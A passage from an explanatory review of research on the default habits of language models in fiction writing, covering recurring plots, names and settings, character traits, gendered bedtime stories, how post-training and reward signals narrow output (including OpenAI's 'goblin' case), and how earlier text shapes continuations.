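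The study has no human stories written to the same request, so it shows what models write by default but not how far that differs from what people would write. Rettberg and Wigers point out that Hallmark films were already very uniform before any model wrote one. Newer models may also have moved away from this plot. In StoryScope, GPT-5.4 stood out among the five models for leaving reconciliations partial or ambiguous, although StoryScope's prompts were far more detailed.

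### The same details in every draft

A user who sends the same prompt repeatedly sees a narrower kind of repetition. StoryScope cannot show this because it has only one story per model for each prompt. *Echoes in AI* (Xu, Jojic and colleagues, 2025) studied it in GPT-4 and LLaMA-3, which were already becoming outdated when the study appeared.

One example uses "Give It Up", a very short story by Franz Kafka. A man on his way to the station asks a policeman for directions, and the policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. Given the first part of the story, GPT-4 wrote 100 continuations, none of which resembled Kafka's. The policeman tells the man to take the second left in 50 of them and the second right in 18. A bakery serves as a landmark in 16 of the 100.

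Most people would expect a policeman to give directions, so that detail shows little about the model. The second left is better evidence of a preference, because nothing in the story calls for it. It seems freshly invented in any one draft, and readers would notice the repetition only after several.

To measure such repetition, the team devised what they call the Sui Generis score, after the Latin for "of its own kind". They divide a story into segments and cut it off after segment $j$. A model then writes many new continuations from that point. Let $p_{i,j}$ be the share of these continuations that contain something like the later segment $i$. GPT-4 judges the likeness and ignores details such as names and dates. The score for segment $i$ is

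$$SG_i=\frac{-\sum_{j=1}^{i-1}\lambda^{j}\log p_{i,j}}{\sum_{j=1}^{i-1}\lambda^{j}}$$

where $\lambda$ is a constant below 1. The logarithm makes rare events score high. The powers of $\lambda$ give the most weight to continuations that start early, when the model has read little of the story and has the least reason to arrive at the same event.

Suppose the third segment of a story about a locksmith reveals that the locked box belongs to her dead mother. In this example, the figures are invented and $\lambda=0.5$. If the twist appears in 50% of continuations from the first segment and 90% of those from the first two segments, it scores 0.50. If it appears in 1% and 10%, it scores 3.84.

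The team applied the score to 100 stories, about 3,700 segments in total, from a Reddit writing forum and Wikipedia summaries of television episodes. Machine-written stories often consisted of plot elements that recurred in the model's other continuations, while the models rarely reproduced what happened in the human stories. Higher-scoring segments also tended to surprise human readers more, though the relationship was moderate.

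The comparison favors the human stories in one respect, because each machine story is compared with other drafts by the same author, while each human story is compared with drafts by someone else. Kafka might also have repeated plot elements if he had written the ending 100 times. The team's strongest evidence against this objection is that plot elements also recurred between GPT-4 and LLaMA-3, which come from different companies. A test in which 100 people continue the same passage would show how unusual the repetition is. For a user who keeps asking one model for another version, however, what matters is how similar that model's stories are to each other.

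### Characters

Whether a character's story feels finished is one of eight properties that Brei, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *CASPER in the Machine*, used to compare human and machine characters. They took the properties from the literary scholar Baruch Hochman, who arranged them as pairs of opposites:

| Pair | What separates the two |
|---|---|
| Stylized or natural | Whether the character is exaggerated or idealized, or resembles an ordinary person |
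| Coherent or incoherent | Whether actions, speech and inner life fit together |
| Whole or fragmentary | Whether the story gives enough detail for a complete personality |
| Literal or symbolic | Whether the character is only an individual or also stands for an idea |
| Complex or simple | Whether several traits or motives interact, or one dominates |
| Transparent or opaque | Whether the reader learns the character's thoughts and motives |
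| Dynamic or static | Whether the character changes during the story |
| Closed or open | Whether the ending settles the questions about the character |

The human-written sample was 200 recent stories from a Reddit forum for short fiction, 50 in each of four genres. Llama-70B turned each story into a prompt, and eight models wrote 4,400 stories from the prompts. The models were GPT-4o-mini and seven open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters from the Llama, Phi-3 and Mistral families. All eight are older or smaller than the models in StoryScope. Llama-70B then labeled the protagonist of every story on each of the eight pairs.

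On seven pairs, most human and most machine protagonists received the same label. The exception was closure, since most human stories left something about the protagonist unresolved while most machine stories did not. The other pairs showed smaller differences. Machine protagonists were more often stylized and symbolic, and more often changed during the story. Brei and colleagues suspect that many of them simply go from sad to joyful, which would count as change and suit a story with a moral.

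Protagonists were overwhelmingly coherent, whole and transparent, whether humans or models wrote them. A user who wants a mysterious main character is therefore asking for something rare in human fiction too.

The labels are rough. Expert readers agreed with one another only moderately, at 0.56 out of 1, and Llama-70B did worse. Still, StoryScope supports the closure finding, because it also found fewer loose ends in machine stories while using published fiction instead of amateur stories and a completely different set of models. Both studies used a model to turn human stories into prompts, so an error at that step could affect both in the same way.

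The models tend to write closed endings, but there are many exceptions. In science fiction and fantasy, only 59% of the machine protagonists had a closed ending. Closure also varied a great deal between runs. Every run had the same closure label for just 3% of the prompts, compared with 30% for stylization. A writer who dislikes a tidy ending can probably get an open one by asking for the story again, at least from these models.

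Bigger models did not write noticeably different characters. Brei and colleagues found nearly identical averages for models with at least 14 billion parameters and smaller ones, except that the smaller models wrote about 10% more stylized protagonists. Model families sometimes differed more. Mistral's characters, for example, were more exaggerated and less often had a closed ending. The largest model of known size had 70 billion parameters, so the comparison doesn't show whether much larger models would behave differently.

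A character's name is probably the default that users notice first, but these comparisons are poorly suited to studying it. The StoryScope prompts usually supply the main character's name, and the eight pairs in CASPER don't cover names. Hamilton reports that Amara, Rachel and Mary recur in GPT-3.5 Turbo's output but gives no counts, and a name that one model overuses may disappear in the next version. The evidence on occupations is also limited. The artists, writers and community organizers in gpt-4o-mini's American stories form a clear enough pattern for that model and that request, but the study doesn't show that it extends to other models. Sampling an open prompt repeatedly would measure both names and occupations with little effort.

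### Habits of particular models

Models also differ from one another. *StoryScope* trained a classifier to identify which of the six sources had written a story. Using only the construction features, it scored 68.4%, compared with about 17% for guessing. With style features, it scored 77.3%. Human stories were the easiest to identify, followed by Claude's and GPT's.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the most restrained stories. Their events escalated less than those in stories from any other source, and they often had epilogues but rarely dream sequences. Claude continued literary conventions respectfully instead of subverting them in 62% of its stories, compared with 39% to 56% for the other sources. A user who wants a quarrel between two sisters to escalate may have to push Claude harder than the others, although the study did not test this.

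GPT-5.4 used gossip and rumour to move the plot in 64% of its stories, compared with 44% to 55% elsewhere. It tended to use narrators who look back on events from years or decades later, and its casts were about as large and interconnected as those in human stories. It went against the reader's expectations in 41% of its stories, more often than the other models did.

Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 are harder to tell apart. Gemini wrote the tidiest endings, often with a long winding-down after the climax, and DeepSeek explained important background early where other models held it back. Kimi had almost no distinctive habits, and its stories were near the centre of the range across all the models. The classifier most often confused Gemini with DeepSeek.

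The five models resemble one another more than any of them resembles the human authors. Measured by the average features of their stories, the models are about 1.6 times as far from the human authors as they are from one another. So switching to another model changes some habits, but it probably won't bring a story much closer to published fiction.

Human stories are also more varied. Each premise had one human version and five model versions, and the human one was the most unusual 58% of the time, compared with 17% expected by chance. This compares many human authors with only five models, and a single novelist who wrote ten thousand stories might also look repetitive. But many users share the same few models, so the stories they produce collectively can still be less varied. Individual model stories can be quite unusual. The rarest 1% of the test stories included 42 by people and 41 by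 models, although the models wrote five times as many stories.

### Stories written for a particular listener

A user can say who a story is for without saying what should happen in it. In the bedtime stories that Muthukumarana and colleagues collected, changing "daughter" to "son" in the request shifted the vocabulary from caring towards pursuing goals. On other word lists, stories for sons had 18.9% more words for assertiveness and 13.0% more for ability than stories for daughters, but 14.4% fewer for sociability. Words for family fell by only 3.7%, and words for moral goodness hardly changed.

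The word counts cover every character in a story, and the child listening may not be the same gender as the hero, so the counts don't show whether the hero or another character does the striving. The ability figure is especially weak evidence about the plot because its counts barely matched the human readers' judgments.

The 16 models ranged from Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters to GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The team compared them by their ratio of goal-related to caring words. For all models together, the ratio was 16% higher in stories for sons. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was among the newest models tested, it was about 49% higher, the largest difference. For Mistral 7B it was about 2.5% higher, which is compatible with no difference. The ratio rose for Gemma 3 12B because it used more goal-related words for sons and about as many caring words, whereas GPT-4.1 mainly used fewer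 caring words.

The storyteller's gender made little difference to these two kinds of words, but it did affect sociability words. Sons' stories had about 11% fewer of them than daughters' when the prompt named a woman as the storyteller, and about 18% fewer when it named a man. The gap between sons and daughters also varied with the family's country. Goal-related words were 16% more frequent for sons than for daughters when the prompt mentioned Iran, and less than 1% more frequent when it mentioned the Philippines. These figures describe how models react to a country's name, not the families who live there.

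The team also looked inside one small model, Llama 3.2 with three billion parameters, to see where the difference arises. A language model represents the text it has read as long lists of numbers. The team could tell whether the child was a son or a daughter with more than 99% accuracy from the numbers at the end of the prompt. They then replaced those numbers in a "son" prompt with the ones from a "daughter" prompt, and vice versa. Neither swap changed the vocabulary reliably more than a random change of the same size. One plausible reason is that the original word, "son" or "daughter", was still in the prompt, so the model could use it again for each word it wrote.

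*BIASEDTALES-ML* (Ouyang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) extended this kind of test to eight languages. A typical prompt comes from a working-class Muslim mother in Egypt who wants a bedtime story for her six-year-old boy. The team used every combination of nationality, religion, social class, parent and child, which gave 2,916 prompts per language. Three small open models each wrote five stories per prompt, 349,920 in total. Another model listed each story's settings, cultural references and adjectives for the main character. Human checkers found at least partial support in the story for about 86% of what it listed.

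Qwen-3-8B's stories featured forests and rivers more often for boys, and kitchens and gardens more often for girls. Stories for working-class families had more markets and diligent heroes, while those for wealthy families had more gardens and creative heroes. A parent who mentions money or gender may not have wanted either to shape the story, and a kitchen setting is harder to notice as the model's choice than an insulting remark.

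The differences between boys' and girls' stories can vary with the language. Both eight-billion-parameter models used more words about caring and relationships in girls' stories in every language tested. Qwen's overall pattern of differences was similar in most languages. Llama-3.1-8B's pattern in English had little in common with its pattern in several other languages, and in some cases was reversed. Ouyang and colleagues could say less about Swahili because only about half of the stories requested in Swahili were written in it.

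The smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, showed almost no difference between its stories for boys and girls. The team attributes this to the model's limited vocabulary, since it tended to tell the same generic story for every child.

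## How does training produce these choices?

A language model learns names, plots and moods in pretraining, and post-training seems to make it use far fewer of them. The evidence for this narrowing is fairly good, because a few developers publish copies of a model from each stage of training. The causes are less clear, since the source text, the taste of human raters, automatic judges and safety training could all contribute, and most of the evidence fits more than one of them.

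### What the pretraining text makes common

A model that only predicts text should produce a detail about as often as it appears in similar contexts in its training text. If 30% of the training stories that open like the locksmith's end in a reconciliation, a perfect predictor would end 30% of its own versions that way. Few researchers have looked at what kinds of story the training text contains. Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, measured 11 narrative dimensions, covering agency, setting and events, in about 13 million passages from DOLMA, an open pretraining collection of 3 trillion tokens. They found that these qualities vary by source, topic and format. A developer who excludes one kind of website from the training data therefore probably changes the mix of stories unintentionally.

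Names and settings allow a more direct check. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) sent five bare requests, such as "Write a story" and "Tell me a story", 1,000 times each to each of four models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a small OLMo model. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words. About half had a lighthouse, and 26.5% had a character called Elias. More than half of Claude's stories were titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

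OLMo's developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the model's training data, so Hamilton and Mimno could look for the source of these words. They counted occurrences per million words in the generated stories, in 2,700 contemporary novels and in the fiction they found in OLMo 3's training data:

| Word | Generated stories | Novels | Pretraining fiction | Post-training fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
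| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| clockmaker | 108 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.4 |

Elias is about 600 times as common in the generated stories as in the pretraining fiction, so the models are not simply repeating names that are common on the web. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the prompt "Write a story" calls for a short story on no particular subject, and such stories may well contain more lighthouses than novels or fan fiction do. Sampling stories from OLMo's base model would show whether the preference exists before post-training, but Hamilton and Mimno sampled only finished models.

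### What example answers teach

Post-training usually begins with training on example answers, a step known as supervised fine-tuning. OLMo 3's post-training data as a whole contains 78,958 stories, about three quarters of which come from data derived from WildChat. Many of the stories are fan fiction, and some are crude or sexual. Just under 4% contain any of the 11 words, so if OLMo reproduced this mixture, only about one in 25 of its own stories would contain any of them.

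The 4% figure probably understates how strongly the model learns to associate lighthouses with a bare request. Lighthouse stories are concentrated among generic stories, and a user who names no characters or setting is asking for a generic story. But the share among generic stories would have to be far higher than 4% to explain how often lighthouses appear in the generated stories.

The share also rises over the course of post-training. Hamilton and Mimno found one of the words in 3.0% of the stories among the example answers, 8.0% of those in the comparison data, and 10.9% of those in the data for reinforcement learning, where the model writes answers and a reward signal scores them. For each pair of answers in the comparison data, the count includes only the winner, so we can't tell from these figures whether raters preferred stories with these words. If 8% of the losing stories also had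 a lighthouse or an Elias, the model would not have learned to favor either from the comparisons.

Training a model to imitate examples can make its output either less varied or more varied than the examples, depending on the model and the dataset, according to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026). ("Mode collapse" is the usual term for a model's output shrinking to a few answers.) In the experiments of *Right in the Right Way* (2026), a model trained on examples wrote stories that resembled human ones on the surface but lost coherence and got stuck in loops, which gives developers a reason to train the model further with rewards.

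### How a slight taste for the familiar grows

In the next stage, people or other models compare answers, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that raters have a typicality bias: when two answers are equally good, they tend to prefer the more familiar one. Even a small bias can change a model's output considerably.

Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to some request before this stage. Zhang and colleagues use the logarithm of this probability as a measure of familiarity, since a base model gives high probability to text that resembles what it has read. The reward for an answer is then

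$$r(y)=u(y)+\alpha\log\pi_0(y)$$

where $u(y)$ is the answer's real merit and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. Training looks for new probabilities $\pi$ that earn a high average reward without moving too far from the old ones:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

The KL term measures how far the new probabilities have moved, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving. This problem has a known solution, in which each old probability is multiplied by $\exp(r(y)/\beta)$ and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. Putting the biased reward into that solution gives

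$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_0(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{u(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

If several answers have equal merit, the last factor is the same for all of them and cancels. This leaves the original probabilities, raised to the power $1+\alpha/\beta$ and rescaled. Any positive bias makes that power greater than 1.

Suppose a locksmith story has three possible endings of equal merit, and the model originally gives the reconciliation 50%, the parting 30% and the open ending 20%. If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, the power is 2. The squares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, and dividing each by their sum, 0.38, gives new probabilities of about 65.8%, 23.7% and 10.5%. The reconciliation was 2.5 times as likely as the open ending and is now 6.25 times as likely, although no rater disliked open endings. With a power of 5, the reconciliation would reach 92% and the open ending would fall below 1%.

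The example treats each ending as a single text, but the formula applies to whole texts, not to types of ending. Suppose instead that the reconciliation comes in ten equally likely versions, each at 5%, while the parting and the open ending have one version each. Squaring now gives the reconciliations 16% in total and raises the parting to 58%. So a typicality bias favours the most predictable texts, but whether it also makes happy endings more common depends on how many different ways the model has of writing them.

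*Verbalized Sampling* checks that raters have the bias using HelpSteer, a collection of answers that people rated separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Across 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, the more familiar answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model as the measure of familiarity and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another. When the difference in familiarity between the two answers went from one standard deviation below average to one above, an answer's chance of getting the higher helpfulness rating rose by 17 to 19 percentage points.

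This is good evidence that predictable answers get higher ratings, but weaker evidence about why. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and the clearer one may be both easier to predict and more helpful, in which case the raters are rewarding merit. HelpSteer also consists of answers from an assistant, and correctness means little for a story. The estimates can't be put straight into the formula to get the power for a real model, because they use the average log-probability per token, while the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer.

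Random numbers make a cleaner test, because no number has more merit than another. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) asked Llama 3.1 for a random integer from 0 to 10. The base model's answers were fairly even, with a slight lead for 7. After post-training, the model gave 7 far more often, as the formula predicts. However, a version trained only on example answers, before any learning from comparisons, also favoured 7, though less than the other post-trained versions. Rater bias therefore can't fully explain the result unless it reached the model through the examples.

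### What automatic judges reward

Models now do much of the rating, and their ratings also seem to favor familiar text. *Verbalized Sampling* also tests five base models on four collections of comparisons. In UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 rated, the base models gave the preferred answer the higher probability 58% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for chance. In the two collections that people rated, the range was 52% to 61%. These comparisons don't control for correctness, so some of the agreement must come from better answers being more probable.

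Automatic judges may narrow a model's choices further, because a reward signal gives each answer one score where readers would give many. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 31,250 human judgments of answers to open-ended requests, with 25 people judging each item. Reward models and model judges matched these judgments less well when the answers were similar in quality but individual tastes differed. Many pairs of stories fit that description. If half of readers prefer a story with a parting and half prefer one with a reconciliation, a judge that always scores the reconciliation slightly higher will steadily train the model away from partings.

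Training with a reward pushes stories in a direction that depends on the judge, and not always towards comfort. In *Right in the Right Way*, the models trained with rewards won the most comparisons. But when models were trained on the reward without human examples, more than half of their stories had an ominous tone, and 30% were overwritten, compared with almost none from the other methods. This may be relevant to Gemini 3 Flash's bleak settings in StoryScope, though nobody has traced those to a reward.

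### How a reward for one personality spread goblins

Researchers can rarely trace a model's habit to the reward that caused it. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how OpenAI did so for a verbal tic. The tic appeared in chat answers, mostly as metaphors, so the case applies to fiction only by analogy.

After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking the model's verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had seen it use "goblin" and "gremlin" several times asked for the check to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases didn't seem alarming at the time. A few months later, with GPT-5.4, mentions of the creatures became much more common.

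ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the "Nerdy" one had instructions to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. It produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. That is nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

The instructions explained part of this, but goblins had also become more frequent from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training also played a part. It compared answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that did not. The reward signal for the Nerdy personality stood out because it gave higher scores to the answers with those words in 76.2% of the datasets audited. OpenAI had meant the signal to reward playfulness, but it apparently also rewarded goblin metaphors because they seemed playful.

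The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but the habit spread to answers without them. OpenAI tracked mentions of goblins during training with and without those instructions, and both rose by nearly the same proportion. If mentions tripled in Nerdy answers, for example, they roughly tripled in ordinary ones too, though from a much lower starting point. Training changes a single set of numbers inside the model, which all the personalities share.

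The model's own answers then probably made its overuse of goblins worse. Developers reuse some of the answers a model writes during reinforcement learning as examples for later fine-tuning. Answers that mentioned goblins scored well, some of them became examples, and the next round of training taught the model to mention goblins more often. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, and then found other overused creatures, including raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

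OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.4 used those words less after the personality was retired. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never had a Nerdy setting, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did without that setting. For Codex, its coding tool, OpenAI resorted to instructing the model not to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant", as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

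The link between the reward and the habit is convincing, because the reward favoured the words and they became more common where it applied. The evidence for the feedback loop is weaker. The fine-tuning data included mentions of goblins, so the loop could have operated, but OpenAI doesn't report training a model without those mentions to measure their effect.

A developer might reward a model for gentle endings in stories for small children and later find that it also writes gentler quarrels between adult sisters. Nobody has shown this happening. It would also be harder to notice than overuse of a word like "goblin", because developers couldn't find softened quarrels by searching for a single word.

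Models can also pick up habits from training on answers written by another company's models. WildChat's chatbots ran on OpenAI models, so many of the example stories that OLMo learned from were probably machine-written.

### Stories before and after post-training

If post-training narrows a model's choices, its base model should write more varied fiction. West and Potts tested this with four-line poems on coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones. For each subject, raters judged five poems from the Llama 3.1 base model and five from each of two post-trained versions, in separate contests for originality, pleasantness and overall preference. The base model wrote the most original poem on all four subjects and the most pleasant on none. Overall preference correlated weakly with pleasantness (0.34) and hardly at all with originality (−0.08). Four subjects is a very small sample, but if other raters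 have similar tastes, training on their preferences would not reward originality.

The most detailed evidence about stories is Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*. They took published stories, cut each one off at four different points, and had four versions of the same 32-billion-parameter OLMo model continue from there. The versions were the base model, the model after example answers, the model after comparisons, and the final model after reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can verify. Because all four share the same pretraining, differences between them should come from post-training. These are the results for 3,023 *New Yorker* stories:

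| Measure | Human | Base | After examples | After comparisons | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of topic shifts | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Variety of style across stories (human = 1) | 1.00 | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

Unevenness is high when a story stays with one subject for several sentences and then jumps, and low when it moves on in equal steps. In the final model, it is 22% below the human level. The drop in stylistic variety looks larger, but the base model was six times as varied as the human authors, probably because its prose was erratic as well as inventive.

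The large drop in variety between the base model and the next version is also hard to interpret, because the base model got only the beginning of the story, while the later versions got an instruction to continue it. The request stayed the same during the next step, learning from comparisons, and variety fell again, from 0.84 to 0.49. Continuations of the same opening also became more alike, which a user who keeps asking for new drafts would notice. The variation among five of them was 83% of the base model's after training on example answers, and only about 40% after the comparisons. The final stage barely changed this variation. For this model, learning from comparisons is the best-supported cause of near-identical drafts.

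The results on emotion are less clear than Li and colleagues suggest. An automatic classifier labelled about 47% of the sentences from OLMo's base model as conflict, compared with 20% in the human endings and 7.5% in the final model's. They conclude that post-training overshoots and leaves the emotions further from the human level than before. It does overshoot, but the final model's share of conflict is closer to the human level than the base model's. The same is true of surprise and curiosity, and the two models are about equally far off for neutral sentences. In three other model families, post-training reduced the combined share of conflict and surprise from 55–68% to 33–39%, just under the human 41%. Post-training seems to have corrected melodrama in the base models, though it went too far in OLMo's case.

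The final model became less responsive to the kind of fiction it was continuing. Li and colleagues also used stories from a self-publishing site and writing workshops. These stories contain much less conflict and surprise than those in the *New Yorker*. The human collections differed by up to 17.8 percentage points in conflict and surprise, but the final model's continuations of them differed by only 3.3.

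Models from different companies also resemble one another, which Jiang and colleagues call an "artificial hivemind". They sampled 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests and scored how similar pairs of answers were in meaning, where 1 means identical. In 79% of the combinations of model and request, the model's answers had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. In their best-known example, 25 models wrote metaphors about time, and the answers appeared to fall into two groups, time as a river and time as a weaver.

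Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute much of this. With 15 newer models, 80.5% of metaphors for time included a river, and the rest used many different images, such as a sculptor or a pickpocket. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 subjects they tried. Their more serious objection is to the similarity scores. Two answers to the same request share a subject and a format, so they score fairly high even when their ideas differ. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two or three times as often, so a real effect probably remains, but it is smaller than the raw scores imply. Neither team collected human answers to the same requests.

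The hivemind results also provide little evidence about causes, because they compare models with one another and not with earlier stages of their own training. Jiang and colleagues mention shared data and contamination from other models' output as possible causes, but don't settle the question.

### Which explanation fits which habit

Pretraining text alone can't explain the narrowing, since Li and colleagues' four OLMo versions share the same pretraining and write differently. But it does supply the slight preferences that later stages amplify, such as the base model's for 7. Something similar may have happened with single plotlines in StoryScope, which are the most common choice in human stories and even more common in machine-written ones. A preference for the familiar would produce this pattern.

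This account explains Elias and the goblins less well. Raising probabilities to a power makes common choices more common and rare ones rarer, so a name that was rare in the base model's stories should have nearly disappeared. Either Elias was already common in the base model's generic short stories, or something in post-training favoured the name specifically. OpenAI found a reward that favoured the goblins, but nobody has found one that favoured Elias.

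Hamilton and Mimno speculate that safety training may be one reason for these choices, but they did not test this. Many of the stories in OLMo's post-training data involve copyrighted characters or sexual material. If training discourages both, a lighthouse keeper may be among the safest subjects left. Safety training could also explain the fall in conflict that Li and colleagues measured, since a model that learns to avoid violence might also avoid arguments. Raters who like pleasant stories, or a judge trained to match their preferences, would explain it equally well. To tell these explanations apart, a developer would have to repeat one model's post-training with only the safety examples removed, and then with only the raters or the judge replaced. Li and colleagues identify controlled changes of this kind as the missing step.

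## How does the text already written shape what the model adds?

Training determines what a model is likely to write at the start of a story. After that, every new paragraph changes what is likely to follow, whether the user or the model wrote it. In effect, the model uses the story so far as evidence of what kind of story it is. This helps keep the story consistent, but it also lets early choices that nobody asked for influence later ones.

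### The story so far as evidence

Suppose a user and a model take turns writing about the locksmith, and the story could turn out consoling or bleak. (All the numbers in this illustration are invented.) At the start, the model gives the consoling story a probability of 80% and the bleak one 20%. The user writes a paragraph in which the locksmith finds the shop empty and her sister gone. Such a paragraph is three times as likely in a bleak story as in a consoling one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, multiplies the odds by that ratio:

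$$\frac{P(\text{bleak}\mid\text{text})}{P(\text{consoling}\mid\text{text})}=\frac{P(\text{bleak})}{P(\text{consoling})}\times\frac{P(\text{text}\mid\text{bleak})}{P(\text{text}\mid\text{consoling})}$$

The odds of a bleak story were 1 to 4 and are now 3 to 4, or about 43%. A second bleak paragraph makes them 9 to 4, or about 69%. Then the model adds a paragraph in which a neighbour brings soup and promises that the sister will come back. If such a paragraph is three times as likely in a consoling story as in a bleak one, the odds return to 3 to 4. The model's paragraph has cancelled one of the user's because the formula doesn't include who wrote each paragraph. A chatbot's input does contain markers that separate the user's text from the chatbot's, so the chatbot could learn to give the user's paragraphs more weight.

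The model's own paragraphs add randomness. Suppose three in four paragraphs of a bleak story are bleak, compared with one in four in a consoling story. If the model assigns a 43% probability to the story being bleak, its next paragraph has a 46% chance of being bleak. A bleak paragraph raises the probability of a bleak story to 69%, and any other paragraph lowers it to 20%. The average over many drafts stays at 43%, so conditioning on its own paragraphs would not by itself push this ideal model towards its default. Any single draft, however, soon favours one kind of story, and a paragraph that came out consoling by chance affects the probability as much as one the user planned.

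Real models seem to update their reading of a story in roughly this way. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) stopped a model after each sentence of a story and asked it to rate how happy or sad the story was from 0 to 10. In one story, the happiness rating dropped when the hero fell into a hole, the sadness rating rose when he found frightened creatures trapped there, and both changes reversed when he rescued them. The team could also shift the ratings by changing the model's internal numbers. The experiment examined how a model reads a story and did not test whether it would continue the story in the same mood.

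The illustration probably gives later paragraphs too much weight. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) studies models that pick up a persona from example answers, and it assumes that each further example counts for less than the one before. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) uses a similar rule, in which the logarithm of the odds after $N$ pieces of evidence is

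$$b+\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $b$ is the logarithm of the starting odds, $\gamma$ is the strength of the evidence, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly further evidence loses value. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, the user's second bleak paragraph raises the probability of the bleak story only to 54%, and it takes eleven such paragraphs to exceed 90%, compared with four in the simple version. Neither work tests this rule on stories. *Belief or Circuitry?* also raises the possibility that models copy recent text instead of weighing evidence. Copying and weighing evidence would both make a bleak story continue bleakly, so a user could hardly tell which one the model was doing.

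### Repetition that feeds itself

Older language models often got stuck repeating one sentence. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, give the example of a model continuing an article about a lunar crater. It wrote that the crater lies "on the southern edge of the northern highlands", then kept repeating the sentence. The model was small, with 750 million parameters, and was trained on Wikipedia text, where only about 0.02% of sentences repeat the one before.

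To find the cause, the team put up to 100 copies of a sentence into the context and measured how likely the model was to repeat each word. One copy raised the probability of more than 90% of the words, and further copies raised it more until it levelled off. This happened even with strings of random words, but the probability rose faster and higher for sentences that were likely from the start.

That last result could matter for authorial preferences because a model's default phrases are, by definition, ones to which it assigns high probability. The model may therefore start repeating them sooner than it would repeat an unusual phrase of the user's. But the experiment measured exact copies of sentences in a small, old model. Looser repetition, such as a heroine whose chest tightens in every scene, may not reinforce itself in the same way.

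Some evidence suggests a milder effect in newer models. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-5.2, answer messages from real conversations. When the context included all the earlier chatbot replies, the models sometimes rehashed them instead of addressing the new message. When the team replaced each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary, the typical answer became about 25% shorter and was often as good or better. Creative writing was one of six subjects, which also included mathematics and coding, so this is only partly evidence about fiction.

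### Early assumptions that persist

When a user reveals what they want bit by bit, the model fills in the rest with assumptions and tends to keep them. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split complete requests into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one per message. The simulated user began one maths problem with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" and only later said how many snowballs he makes in an hour and how many melt.

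Across 15 models and six tasks, the average score fell from about 90% when the models got the complete request to 65% when they got it in pieces over several messages. Splitting the request caused little of the drop, since models given the same pieces as a list in one message did 95% as well as with the original wording. The drop came from the back-and-forth, in which models filled in missing details, gave a full answer too early, and then built on that answer even when it was wrong. Their best runs were only somewhat worse than with the complete request, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, as one would expect if a lucky or unlucky early guess shapes everything after it.

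None of the six tasks was fiction, and the models date from 2025 or earlier, but someone who develops a story in conversation is in a similar position. For example, a user asks for an opening scene about a locksmith, and the model gives her a warm, talkative family. Three messages later, the user explains that the locksmith hasn't spoken to her brother in ten years. The model may add the estrangement and keep the warmth. In fiction, unlike in a maths problem, a detail isn't wrong when the model invents it. If the user says nothing about the talkative family, it becomes part of the story.

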